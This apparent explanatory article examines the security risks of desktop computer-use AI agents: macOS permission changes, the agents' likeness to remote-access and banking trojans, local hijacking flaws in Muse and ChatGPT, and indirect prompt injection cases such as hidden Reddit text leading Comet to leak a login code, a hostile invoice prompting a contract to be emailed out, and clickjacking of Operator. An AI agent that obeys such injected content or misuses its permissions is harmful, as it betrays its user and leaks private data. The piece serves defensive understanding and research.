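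An indicator that is almost always on can be a security problem as well as a nuisance. A window manager controls other apps all day, so its user would see the indicator most of the time and would probably stop looking at it. Viticci mentions reports of a Terminal command that turns the indicator off. That would remove the annoyance, but also the warning when an agent started to control something unexpected.

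Other reactions were more favorable. John Gruber, a longtime Apple commentator, had worried that the company would go too far, but after seeing the first details he wrote that the changes gave users "more, not less, control", as Hackett reports. Viticci had feared that Apple would abolish Full Disk Access and was relieved that it hadn't, though he has some sympathy for the objection that Apple benefits commercially from the warnings. Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, has comparable access to the user's data but doesn't trigger the same prompts or appear in the list of apps with Full Disk Access, so a user choosing between Siri and a rival sees an alarming message only about the rival.

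The changes apply only to new permission requests. If a user gave an agent full control in the summer or autumn of 2026, the agent will keep it after the update unless the user changes this in System Settings. Muse alone had more than 10 million downloads by mid-November, and although many of those were on phones, a good number of Macs may already have an agent with such broad permissions.

Apple made exceptions for software that can't work with partial access. Developers of disk backup apps and assistive technology can apply for an entitlement, a special authorisation from Apple that keeps the earlier behaviour for new installations. Apps that Apple already knows about keep the earlier behaviour for now without applying. These exceptions protect blind users from the problem of the approved list, but they let Apple decide what counts as assistive technology. An agent that operates a computer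 for someone who can't use their hands could reasonably be classed as assistive technology as well as an agent.

The third beta, out by 4 December, added an option called Private Folders. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) explains that an app can use it to request particular sensitive folders instead of the entire disk. The previous beta let the user narrow a broad request, while this option lets the developer make a narrow one from the start. The prompt shows the user how many emails or messages the app could read, as *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (AppleInsider, 2026) also highlights. A figure such as 40,000 emails may give people more pause than a general privacy warning, though no one has yet published a test of whether it changes their decisions.

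macOS 27.3 had not shipped by 6 December 2026. It was still in its third beta, as covered that day by Levytam (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*. Until the final version comes out, Macs on the released software have the single switch, and Apple may still change the details.

### When the employer owns the Mac

Companies often configure their employees' computers remotely with mobile device management tools. Administrators could once use these tools to give an app the Accessibility permission without the employee seeing anything. Apple decided to end this before it made the changes for agents. In *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, another thread on the developer forum, an Apple engineer quotes documentation that lists such grants as deprecated from macOS 26.2 and removed in 27.0.

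Apple's replacement shows the employee a single prompt on a managed Mac, which names the organisation and the app and gives the organisation's reason for the request. If the employee chooses "Allow", which is the default, the app receives all the permissions that the organisation selected. If they choose "Not Now", macOS prompts for each permission in the usual way.

Developers of security and monitoring software objected strongly. One complained that an employee could switch off a required tool by declining a prompt. Another problem was that some of these programs run entirely in the background, with no window from which to ask for consent. The Apple engineer replied that the change was deliberate and said, "We really want the user to be in control here."

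Some security software needs the Accessibility permission to work, and an employee who refuses it may leave the company less able to detect an attack. But an employer who can grant the permission without the employee knowing could give it to an AI agent, or to software that records everything the employee types.

In practice, the restriction was weaker than the documentation suggests. Testers in *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent* got conflicting results from the fifth beta of macOS 27. One team found that the Mac accepted the old configuration but ignored the part about Accessibility. Another found that the configuration worked on a freshly erased machine, but after the user turned the permission off and on again, macOS reported it as active while the app's requests failed. Apple acknowledged that it was still fixing bugs. After the sixth beta,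 testers reported that administrators' grants worked again and that users could switch them off. One found the switch locked for a command-line program, which he took to be a bug.

In the fifth beta, the team whose Accessibility grant failed found that Full Disk Access, set in the same configuration, still worked. At that stage, an employer could silently give an app access to an employee's files, even where it could not let the same app click.

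### Windows, Android and the iPhone

Windows has traditionally stayed closer to the old rule that an ordinary desktop program has the rights of the person running it. A program can usually read other programs' windows through Microsoft's accessibility interface, capture the screen, and simulate clicks and keystrokes without a separate permission for each. The main barrier is between levels of privilege. A program with ordinary rights can't send clicks to one running as an administrator, and the prompt for administrator rights normally appears on a separate, protected desktop that other programs can't operate. Assistive software can cross part of this barrier if it has a trusted digital signature and is installed in a protected folder.

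A Windows user may therefore install an agent and never see a Windows permission prompt about controlling other apps. Restrictions have to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's own settings or the separate workspace Microsoft has developed for agents.

Android restricts file access more than either desktop system, since by default no app can open another app's private data. To control other apps, an app must provide an accessibility service. The user turns this service on in the phone's settings, after a warning that it can view and control the screen. Since Android 13, users have also had to complete an extra step before they can turn it on for many apps installed from outside an app store.

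Android has a separate permission for notifications, which Muse used to read Signal messages in the Reuters test. An app with this permission receives the text of notifications, which for a chat app often includes the message itself. A Meta employee had found that Muse's setup included this access by default. The colleague whose agent reminded her about her sister's message didn't recall being asked for it.

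The same requests failed on an iPhone because Apple gives other developers' apps no general permission to read or operate the rest of the phone. This restriction also prevents a third-party agent on an iPhone from doing most of what the desktop agents do. The agent has to use the functions that developers of other apps have chosen to make available, or operate a computer somewhere else.

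## Why does such an agent resemble malicious software, and where does the likeness end?

Criminals and spies operated other people's computers remotely long before AI companies built agents to do it. Two kinds of malicious software, or malware, especially resemble a computer-use agent. A remote-access trojan lets someone elsewhere see and operate the victim's computer. An Android banking trojan does much the same on a phone, usually by abusing Android's accessibility services, in order to steal money. Security researchers call both trojans because they get onto a device by posing as something harmless.

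Gh0st RAT, a remote-access trojan, let its operators watch a victim's screen, record keystrokes, copy files and turn on the camera. In 2009, Canadian researchers found it in GhostNet, an espionage network of at least 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries. An agent with the broadest Mac permissions could do most of the same things.

### Five shared traits

Both kinds of malware read the screen. A remote-access trojan sends its operator pictures of the desktop, much as a harness sends screenshots to a model. An Android trojan can also take the text directly from the accessibility interface. In 2020 the Dutch security company ThreatFabric described a version of Cerberus, a trojan its makers rented to other criminals, that could copy one-time login codes from Google Authenticator while the app displayed them. Cerberus didn't have to break any encryption to do this, and neither did Muse when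 it read Signal messages in the Reuters test.

Agents and some malware both send synthetic input. A banking trojan can fill in a transfer form in the bank's own app on the victim's phone, so the bank receives the request from a device it already knows. An agent's clicks also reach a bank or mail service from the user's device and login, so the service can't easily tell whether the user chose them.

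Android trojans also use synthetic input to get more permissions. Once the victim has turned on the accessibility service, the trojan can press "Allow" on later prompts. Apple has tried to stop programs from answering macOS prompts this way, but Patrick Wardle, founder of the Mac security non-profit Objective-See, showed in 2018 and 2019 that malware could get around the protection.

Both kinds of malware run in the background and usually try to stay hidden. Octo, an Android trojan that ThreatFabric described in 2022, can black out the phone's screen and silence its notifications while its operator works. Agents don't hide like this, but they can also run without an open window. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Muse's Mac app keeps running after the user closes its window.

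Malware usually receives commands from a command-and-control server, a computer that the attacker runs or rents. A desktop agent's harness communicates with the developer's servers in a similar way, but the user sets the task.

Finally, agents and malicious software both send data out. Agents do this with every screenshot, and OpenAI's Computer History collects more than a single task requires. It builds a timeline of what someone does on their Mac and turns it into summaries that ChatGPT can use later. It draws on "interaction events" and on text available through macOS accessibility features, according to OpenAI's description in Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*. Spyware collects much the same material in secret, whereas OpenAI lets users review and delete the summaries. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* explains that OpenAI deletes the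 raw activity data once a summary is ready but stores the summary on its own servers.

Much Mac malware is less like an agent. An infostealer, for example, copies passwords and other valuable data, sends them to the attacker and may never need to click on anything. CrashStealer, an infostealer covered in SecureMac's *CrashStealer, macOS 27 Betas, Privacy Risks, and the Rise of AI Agents* (2026), disguises itself as an Apple crash-reporting tool. New Mac malware appears often enough for a yearly survey, and Wardle's *The Mac Malware of 2025* (2026) is the tenth in a row.

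### Honest software with the same traits

Plenty of useful software does these things too. A screen reader can read the text of every window and press buttons, and it may start running when its user logs in. NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, has included remote access since 2025, so one user can let another operate their computer.

Remote-support tools such as TeamViewer have all five traits. A technician sees the customer's screen, moves the mouse and copies files, sometimes while nobody is at the machine. Companies also use office-automation software, for example to copy invoices from emails into an old accounting program overnight. A central server often assigns the jobs and collects the results.

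| | Screen reader | Remote-support tool | Office-automation software | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the screen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sends synthetic input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs in the background | Yes | Often | Often | Often |
| Takes instructions from a distant server | Not normally | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Sends data out | Not normally | Yes | Often | Yes |
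| Who or what chooses each action | The user | A technician | The author of a script | A model |

Treating every program with these traits as malicious would deprive employers of the tools they use to maintain their computers, and blind employees of the screen readers they need to do their jobs. Antivirus companies have long accepted this, and many put remote-control tools in a separate category, often called riskware, and let the customer decide whether to allow them.

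The same program can be a remote administration tool or malware, depending on who is using it. The French programmer who wrote DarkComet offered it as a free tool for remote administration. He stopped developing it in 2012, after reports that the Syrian government had used it to spy on its opponents.

The likeness doesn't make agents malware, but it is a reason for caution, because attackers already misuse legitimate remote-support tools. In January 2023, American cybersecurity agencies warned that criminals had tricked federal employees into installing two of them, ScreenConnect and AnyDesk, for a scam aimed at the victims' bank accounts. The criminals had no need to write a trojan because these commercial products already did what they wanted.

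Agents differ most from the older tools in the last row of the table. To misuse a remote-support tool, an attacker has to steal credentials or persuade someone to accept a connection. To misuse office-automation software, the attacker generally has to change the script. To misuse an agent, the attacker may only need to put text where the model will read it.

### Which safeguards survive a hijack?

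People normally distinguish an agent from a trojan because the user consented to the agent, its developer is known, its code is signed and it works in the open. These differences are real when the agent follows its user's instructions, but weaker when the instructions come from an attacker.

Consent is the weakest of the differences between an agent and malware. The victim of an Android banking trojan has often formally consented too, by turning on the accessibility service for an app that claimed to be a browser update. An agent's user is better informed and wants what they agreed to. But macOS doesn't record what the user granted a permission for, so a hijacked agent can still use it.

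*ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, August 2026) reported that one person could give ChatGPT access to years of Apple Messages conversations. The user's friends in those conversations haven't consented to this, and an attacker who hijacked an agent with that access could read their messages too.

Android banking trojans often obstruct their own removal, for instance by closing the settings page when the victim opens it. Commercial agents have no such function, so a user can still withdraw consent by revoking the permission or quitting the app. This helps only after the user notices that something is wrong.

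A known developer is more useful after an attack than during one. The developer didn't write the attacker's instructions, so its good reputation is no evidence that a particular click is safe. But it can fix the product and, because it runs the model, stop every copy of the agent at once, whereas victims of Gh0st RAT had no such company to contact. Even reputable developers don't fix every flaw that researchers report, and OpenAI decided to leave one in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

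A code signature shows which developer signed an app and whether anyone has altered its files since. A prompt injection changes only what the model reads, not the app's files, so a valid signature stays valid after the agent is hijacked.

The signature is also only as trustworthy as the developer's control over its signing keys, and two incidents in 2026 put OpenAI's keys at risk. In March, a fault in the automated process for signing its Mac apps exposed the signing material, which OpenAI replaced as a precaution. In May, an attack through TanStack, a widely used collection of open-source components, affected the company's keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI re-signed all its apps and, in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, told Mac users to update by 12 June. It found no evidence in either case that anyone had misused the keys.

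macOS relies on these certificates when it decides whether to open an app or block it, as AppleInsider's *Another OpenAI hack puts ChatGPT Mac users on an update deadline* explains. Some people with older versions of ChatGPT, Codex or Atlas got a warning that the app contained malware, and macOS moved it to the trash. The likely reason was a security incident at OpenAI, according to heise online's *Alleged malware*. Those apps were presumably behaving as they always had. If so, macOS rejected genuine agents because of their certificates, while a hijacked agent with a current certificate would have passed the same check.

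The agent works visibly, and this is the only difference from malware that can help during a hijack. Text on a web page can change what the model chooses to do, but it normally can't switch off the preview pane or the harness's record. Muse, for example, gives its user a log of what it has done and plans to do. The log helps only if somebody looks at it. Even a user who is watching may not notice anything odd, since attaching a file and pressing "Send" at an attacker's request looks like ordinary office work.

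### The effect on detection

Security software used to recognise malware mainly by comparing files with those of known malicious programs. Attackers responded by constantly changing their files, so defenders began to look at behaviour as well. Security software can reasonably raise an alarm when a little-known program captures the screen, sends synthetic input and keeps contacting a remote server, but approved agents also do all of this in everyday use.

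An invented example shows how much the alarm loses. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and five of them have a remote-access trojan. Its security software raises an alert for any program that both captures the screen and sends synthetic input. It catches all five trojans, along with honest programs on 20 other computers:

5 / (5 + 20) = 20%

One alert in five is real, and a security team can check 25 alerts. Then 2,000 employees with clean computers install an agent:

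5 / (5 + 20 + 2,000) ≈ 0.25%

The software still catches every trojan, but now only one alert in 405 is real. The team will probably exempt the approved agents, most likely by their code signatures, and get back to 25 alerts. The exemption makes the alert useful again for finding ordinary trojans, but the software no longer raises it when an attacker works through an approved agent.

Banks have a similar problem. Some of their fraud systems look at how a customer types, because software tends to enter text faster and more evenly than a person. In October 2025, ThreatFabric described Herodotus, an Android banking trojan that pauses for random intervals between characters to make its typing look human. A customer's own agent may type like a machine for legitimate reasons. If the bank blocks machine-like typing, it locks out customers who use agents, but if it accepts such typing, trojans no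 longer need to imitate human typing.

Network traffic is also less useful for detecting a hijacked agent. Defenders share lists of known command-and-control servers, and a connection to one of them is strong evidence of an infection. But a hijacked agent exchanges screenshots and commands with the same company servers as one that hasn't been hijacked. Malware can also hide in traffic to AI services without using an agent. SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft described in November 2025, received its commands through OpenAI's API, so its traffic on the victim's network looked like connections to a legitimate AI service. OpenAI disabled the account the attackers had used.

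An employer may not know that an agent is present. Columbus found no administrator's console for Muse and no way to export its records to a company's monitoring system. Many companies watch for new OAuth grants, which appear when a user gives one service access to their account on another. If an employee instead gives Muse an API key, a secret string that programs use as a password, no such grant appears. Security staff would have to check the records of the service that issued the key.

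Unlike a trojan, an agent can give defenders a record of the user's request alongside the actions that followed. If the user asks for a calendar entry and the agent then searches a mailbox for bank statements, the mismatch is suspicious even though each click looks normal. Security software on the computer can't make this comparison from synthetic input alone, because it needs the harness's records, which the developer would have to share.

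### How malware can borrow an agent's rights

Malware on a Mac needs permissions just as other apps do, and the user may refuse to grant them. The malware can instead try to act through an app that already has them.

Computer scientists call an app misused in this way a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate rights that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy gave the standard example in 1988. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a working program, had the right to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records, in a file that users had no right to change. A user told the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

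A Mac app can make a similar mistake because macOS generally counts an app's helper programs as part of the app, just as it counts a command-line program as part of Terminal. If malware can get the app or a helper to act for it, macOS checks the trusted app's permissions, not the malware's. wts.dev's *How I "hacked" ChatGPT Atlas... and why it wasn't patched* describes this as stealing the consent given to another app. Wardle wrote about the idea in 2018, days after Apple announced this permission system for the Mac.

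The researcher behind wts.dev found such a flaw in Atlas. If someone tried the browser, let it use the microphone once and never opened it again, malware could later listen through that permission. macOS would still show that the microphone was on, but would name Atlas as the app using it.

OpenAI chose not to fix the flaw. Atlas is built on the same foundation as Google's Chrome, and Chrome's developers don't treat attacks by software already on the computer as security flaws. They argue that such software can tamper with other apps anyway, so the user's security is already lost. The researcher replies that this isn't true on a Mac, because macOS now largely prevents one app from inserting code into another. Malware without permissions is fairly limited on macOS, and a confused deputy gives it access it didn't have.

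I find no easy answer for OpenAI in this exchange.

If the company accepted reports of local attacks, it would also have to decide how to handle flaws inherited from Chrome, and the researcher concedes that the two are hard to separate. The developers of Ghostty, a terminal app, responded differently. The app used to open any program that another app passed to it, and they added a prompt after the same researcher reported this.

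Malware can gain much more by hijacking an agent than by hijacking a browser with microphone access. On 21 September 2026, when Muse had more than 2.5 million downloads, Wardle disclosed a flaw in its Mac app. Malware running under the user's account could take over the agent without any special macOS permissions of its own. It could then abuse the permissions the user had given Muse (Gonzales, 2026, *Meta Muse Flaw Exposed Mac Users*). Wardle also showed that the damage could spread beyond the Mac, using a hijacked Muse session to get the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it.

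Meta fixed the app within a day. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs correctly stressed that the flaw was not a remote exploit, since an attacker first needed software running on the Mac. But Wardle pointed out that attackers can often get that far by tricking a user into running a command. The flaw was in the app on the user's own computer, and Columbus notes that it didn't defeat the protections on Meta's servers, which include keeping the passwords for connected services away from the agent.

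OpenAI fixed a comparable flaw in the ChatGPT Mac app on 25 September. Wardle had found that malware already on a Mac could take control of the app, then read the user's past conversations and use their browser sessions (Loupia, 2026, *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations*). The malware may not need a password, because the user is already logged in to those sessions. Wardle told WIRED that the malware could also operate other programs through ChatGPT (summarised by 林, 2026, in *Apple 擬收緊 Mac 讀檔權限，ChatGPT 已修補漏洞凸顯 AI 代理風險*).

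OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 26.924.20706. The change log credits Wardle and Objective-See and lists the flaw as CVE-2026-100754, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. WIRED published the details on 2 October, a week after the fix and the same day Apple announced its plans to restrict Full Disk Access.

These flaws are less serious than one that any web page could exploit, because the attacker must first get malware onto the Mac. But infostealers reach Macs regularly, and an agent holds in one app the permissions that such malware would otherwise have to obtain one by one. An update fixes the known flaw, but how much the next one would expose depends on what the user has allowed the agent to control. If that is only Mail, malware that takes over the agent gets the user's mail but not every other app on the Mac.

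## How can words on a screen redirect the agent?

An indirect prompt injection needs only text that the agent will read during a task, so anyone who can email the user or comment on a page they visit can attempt one. Wardle's attacks on Muse and ChatGPT, by contrast, needed malware on the victim's Mac.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to such an attack: a user with an honest task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source may hold information the agent needs, but it has no right to direct the agent. The attack succeeds when the agent follows the source's instructions.

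### One input, several authors

Researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt until Greshake, Endres and colleagues published *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), the first full description of indirect injection. They found, 20 months before Anthropic released computer use, that text on a web page could influence Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, when a user opened the page with the chatbot's sidebar on, even if the user couldn't see the text. They named emails, code repositories and images as other routes, and compared processing a stranger's text to running a stranger's program. They also expected that an attacker could state a goal and leave the model to work out the steps, which matters more now that models can carry out long tasks.

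Words on a screen can redirect an agent because the harness combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, the history and the latest screenshot into one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes these inputs as "glued together". He coined the term prompt injection in 2022 and distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone tries to persuade a model to break its developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the person using the model is the victim.

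Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a website builds a command by pasting in what a visitor typed, the visitor can add their own commands. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests a similar fix exists. A language model has no separate place for text that it must never treat as instructions.

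Developers use special markers to label which parts of the input came from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool. In Anthropic's system, a screenshot is labeled as a tool result, although it arrives in the same type of message as the user's words. Developers also train models to give tool results less authority, but the labels help only if the model relies on them.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on labels to tell user messages from tool output. They put the same neutral web text under different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. In the four models tested, the classifier still gave an average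 probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user. The style of the text had a stronger effect on the models' internal activity than the label did.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the success rate was 70% when the model's internal activity most resembled its response to a user's words, and 2% when the resemblance was weakest. In another experiment, injected text that imitated a model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. Rewording the text to remove the imitation while keeping its argument cut the rate to 10%.

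The four models were medium-sized and open, so the figures may not hold for the largest commercial models. Most models that Ye and colleagues tested also ignored a plainly worded injected command nearly every time. The researchers think these models recognised a familiar kind of attack without correctly identifying who had written it. That would explain why an attack that fails can succeed when reworded.

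A model can't ignore every instruction on the screen, because ordinary software is full of them. A form specifies which date format to use, and an expenses portal requires users to attach a receipt before continuing. The user may even ask the agent to carry out the requests in a colleague's email. *Not an A11y* (2026), a paper on phone agents, proposes treating text from the surroundings as untrusted unless the user has explicitly authorised it. The principle is sensible, but few users will say in advance which on-screen messages they authorise.

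An attacker can redirect the agent with on-screen text that makes a harmful step look like a normal part of the task. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people. Such text may contain no suspicious phrase for a filter to find.

### What a screenshot leaves out

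An agent that controls the screen sees more text from outsiders than one that uses an API. An assistant that reads a calendar through an API receives the calendar's fields, while a screenshot also shows everything else on the display. A notification, for example, can show the agent a stranger's words even if the agent never opens the message. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) lists advertisements, reviews, comments, marketplace listings, incoming messages and attachments among the things an attacker may control. In the public attack competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers put hostile text in places such as sidebars and advertisements on otherwise ordinary work pages.

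A screenshot also doesn't preserve where each piece of text came from. A browser records that an advertisement came from a different server than the article around it, and a mail program stores the sender's address for each message. In a screenshot, all of this text is pixels, perhaps next to something the user typed. The model has to infer who wrote each piece from the layout, which an attacker who controls the page can change. The accessibility tree usually shows which app a piece of text belongs to, but not who wrote it.

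*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) lists this missing record of origin as a basic design flaw. It also notes that words in an image can get past filters that inspect only a page's text.

Users may not be able to see the words that redirect their agent. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib reported in October 2025 that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, had followed almost invisible instructions in a screenshot. Another AI browser, Fellou, resisted hidden text somewhat better but obeyed visible instructions on a page when the user merely asked it to visit that page. Chaikin and Sahib had a commercial interest in the subject because they work for Brave, which was developing a competing browser agent. However, Perplexity acknowledged an earlier flaw they had reported in Comet.

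### From one page to the rest of the computer

That earlier flaw let a web page reach the user's mail. Browsers normally prevent this with the same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading the user's data on another. An agent can get around the policy without violating it, because it can read a page on one site and then open the other site as the user would.

In the demonstration, published in August 2025, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page. Chaikin and Sahib report in *Agentic Browser Security* that hidden text in a comment led the agent to go to the user's logged-in mailbox and read a one-time login code. Without any further action by the user, the agent then gave the attacker the code and the user's email address, which were enough to take over the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity tried to fix the flaw, but Chaikin and Sahib later found that the fix was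 incomplete.

A one-time code protects an account because a thief who has the password normally can't read the owner's phone or mailbox. An agent that works in the mailbox can read codes sent there. On a Mac, codes may also appear in Messages or in a notification, so a screenshot can capture one. Anthropic warns developers that prompt injection has worse consequences when an agent uses apps that require a login.

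On a desktop, a hijacked agent may also be able to reach local files or a terminal, where it can start other programs by typing. Anthropic says that Claude asks before using each app and that some apps are off-limits by default, so Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* overstates the danger for the current product when it warns that an injection could let Claude interact with any open app, including a password manager. But approval for an app covers many actions within it. Anthropic also advises Cowork users to be especially careful with screen control, because it bypasses the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools.

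### Why the agent is a confused deputy

A hijacked agent is a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote its company's billing records. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, which were its own right to write in the system folder and the rights of whoever ran it. The compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. Hardy points out that the code was correct until the company gave the compiler the right to write in the system folder.

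Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to change the billing records would have no capability for that file to give, so the compiler could not overwrite the records by mistake.

This is harder to apply to an agent. The compiler received the file's name as a separate input, so its programmers could attach a right to it. The agent's next click may depend on the user's request, a stranger's email or both. The harness receives only the requested click and can't trace it to the words that led to it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason. He thinks developers can make such attacks rarer and less harmful, but probably can't eliminate them as programmers can with an ordinary confused deputy.

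Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) says that an injection into a simple chat app might leak stored data, while one into a model connected to tools could let an attacker run programs on the computer. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) warns that malicious content in a document or an app's interface could cause agents on Windows to steal data or install malware.

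### Willison's three conditions

According to Willison, an attacker could use an agent to steal data if the agent has access to private data, reads content that the attacker could have written, and has a way to send data out. If any of these is missing, the theft should fail. For example, an agent that reads the open web but has no access to private data gives an attacker nothing to steal.

Email alone meets all three conditions, because an inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and an agent that uses it can usually send replies. A browser with logged-in accounts also meets them. Any web request can carry stolen information, even if it only loads an image. The harness keeps earlier screenshots in the history, so the private data and the hostile text don't have to be on the screen at the same time.

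According to Willison, companies have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the specific route a researcher found for getting data out. This is harder with a desktop agent, because it is meant to use the same apps as its owner. In Google's example of making clothing listings, Gemini needs the user's photographs, works on a site where strangers also post, and has to publish something. Few office tasks are as self-contained as editing the user's own photographs in an offline app, where the agent may neither read strangers' content nor send anything out.

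The test covers only one kind of harm, data theft. One scenario in the attack competition used a fake marketing email to make an agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of a summary. No private data would leave the user's account, but the user could miss the deadline. A hijacked agent could also delete files without having access to private data or a way to send anything out.

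### The case of the hostile invoice

Suppose a user asks an agent to save the month's invoices from their email and enter the amounts in an accounting program. One attachment comes from an attacker and contains text meant for the agent.

The mail filter finds no malicious code in the attachment because it contains only words. The agent opens the document, and the harness sends a screenshot to the model. The model should treat everything in the document as material to file. If it takes the attacker's text as part of its task, it has failed to separate the user's instructions from outside content.

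The model then outputs an action that the task doesn't need, such as opening a folder of contracts. A basic harness carries out any valid action, and macOS allows this one if the user has given the agent access to the folder.

Next, the agent takes a contract from the folder into the mail app. macOS limits ordinary apps' access to each other's data, but the user has lifted those limits for the agent so it can copy figures from invoices into the accounts.

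Finally, the agent emails the contract to the attacker. The mail service accepts the message because it comes from a logged-in user. A confirmation prompt could still stop the email if the harness shows one and the user reads it carefully. Otherwise, the Sent folder will contain a message apparently written by the user, with nothing connecting it to the invoice. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, argues that records should show which content influenced which action. With such a record, an investigator could trace the email back to the invoice.

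In this case, only the model made a mistake. The mail filter, macOS and the mail service applied their rules correctly, but none of those rules depends on who wanted the action.

The attacker could also leave out the instructions and send a convincing invoice with a false account number. If the user has asked the agent to pay invoices, it could send money to the attacker while doing exactly what the user asked. This fraud has long worked on people. Teaching the model to ignore instructions in documents wouldn't prevent the fraud, because the invoice contains none.

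### Interfaces that mislead without giving orders

Like the false invoice, a deceptive interface misleads the agent about how to do the task it already has, whereas an injected instruction gives it a new task. The deception might be a false pop-up, a fake button or an invisible layer over a real button.

Jones and colleagues tested such a layer on OpenAI's Operator. They asked it to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. The page had one visible button for entering, aligned with a hidden form on a different site. When Operator clicked the button, it submitted the form and triggered a simulated payment. Attackers have long used this trick, called clickjacking, on people, and a person viewing this page would have had little reason to hesitate.

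Jones and colleagues attribute the result partly to the delay between screenshot and click. But they describe the hidden form as already in place when Operator took its screenshot, so a second screenshot would probably have shown the same harmless button. The agent needed to know what the click would do, which a screenshot doesn't show. Zingrillo and colleagues point out that the same kind of click can open a tab or confirm a bank transfer.

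A defence against injected instructions may do little against deceptive interfaces. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) presents an agent that writes its whole plan before it sees the screen, so that text on a page can't add a step. The plan still needs branches for different situations, such as a page that requires a login. A second model looks at the screen to choose the branch, and a fake button can cause it to choose a dangerous one. The paper calls this attack branch steering.

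Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark for branch steering. They ran 74 attacks on both an ordinary agent and one that planned ahead, and 67 succeeded against the ordinary agent and 65 against the planner. Planning ahead made almost no difference in this test. The ordinary agent used a small open model, so leading commercial agents may do better.

Attackers can also change individual pixels in an image to push a model towards the wrong action, without adding a readable instruction or a fake control. A person may see nothing odd in the image. *SnapGuard* (2026) distinguishes these pixel changes from written instructions on a page.

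Some attacks combine instructions with deception. For example, a fake security warning misrepresents its source and may also tell the agent to press a button. The agent would then have to work out who wrote the warning and what the button does.

### Seven classes of risk

Both kinds of attack appear in the classification by Jones and colleagues, who work at Microsoft. They divide the risks of computer-use agents into seven classes:

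| Class of risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Deceptive interfaces | A false or outdated view of the screen leads the agent to the wrong control |
| Remote code execution | A series of ordinary steps ends with the attacker's program running |
| Exposed reasoning | The model's working notes reveal plans or private details |
| Bypassed human approval | The agent mistakes a risky action for a harmless one and doesn't ask |
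| Indirect prompt injection | The agent follows instructions in content it reads |
| Unclear identity and excessive delegation | Services can't tell the agent from the user, and the agent has more authority than its task needs |
| Harmful content | The agent spreads false information or reveals private facts by combining sources |

One attack can involve several classes. An attacker can start with a deceptive interface or prompt injection, excessive delegation determines what the agent can then do, and remote code execution is one possible result. Jones and colleagues place their clickjacking test in four classes, including prompt injection, although the page they describe gave the agent no instruction.

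In another of their tests, a forum post led Operator through a series of ordinary-looking steps until it ran code from an outside source in its container, a restricted environment on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI has since added protections against the attacks they reported, so these tests don't show how vulnerable today's agents are to them.

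## How often do these attacks succeed, in tests and in real use?

Getting Operator to run an outsider's code once shows that such an attack can work, but not how often. Researchers measure this by running many attacks under the same conditions and calculating the share that reach the attacker's goal, called the attack success rate. Published rates for 2026 models range from zero to more than 90%, and much of that range comes from differences in how the tests are designed.

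### The four parts of a test

A test needs a harmless task, some planted hostile content, a goal for the attacker and a rule for scoring the result. In the hostile invoice example, the task is to save the month's invoices and enter the amounts, and the hostile content is in an attachment the researchers wrote. The attacker's goal is to have a contract sent to a certain address, and a program scores the run by checking whether the contract arrived there. The test runs in a sandbox with invented accounts, so no real contract is sent.

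*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* explains that two benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, used this design for agents that call tools instead of operating a screen. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) applied the design to the desktop. It adds isolated copies of websites to OSWorld's virtual machines, so an attack can begin on a web page and reach the computer's files. Each test's configuration sets where the hostile text appears, what is on the computer at the start, and how a program checks for harm afterwards.

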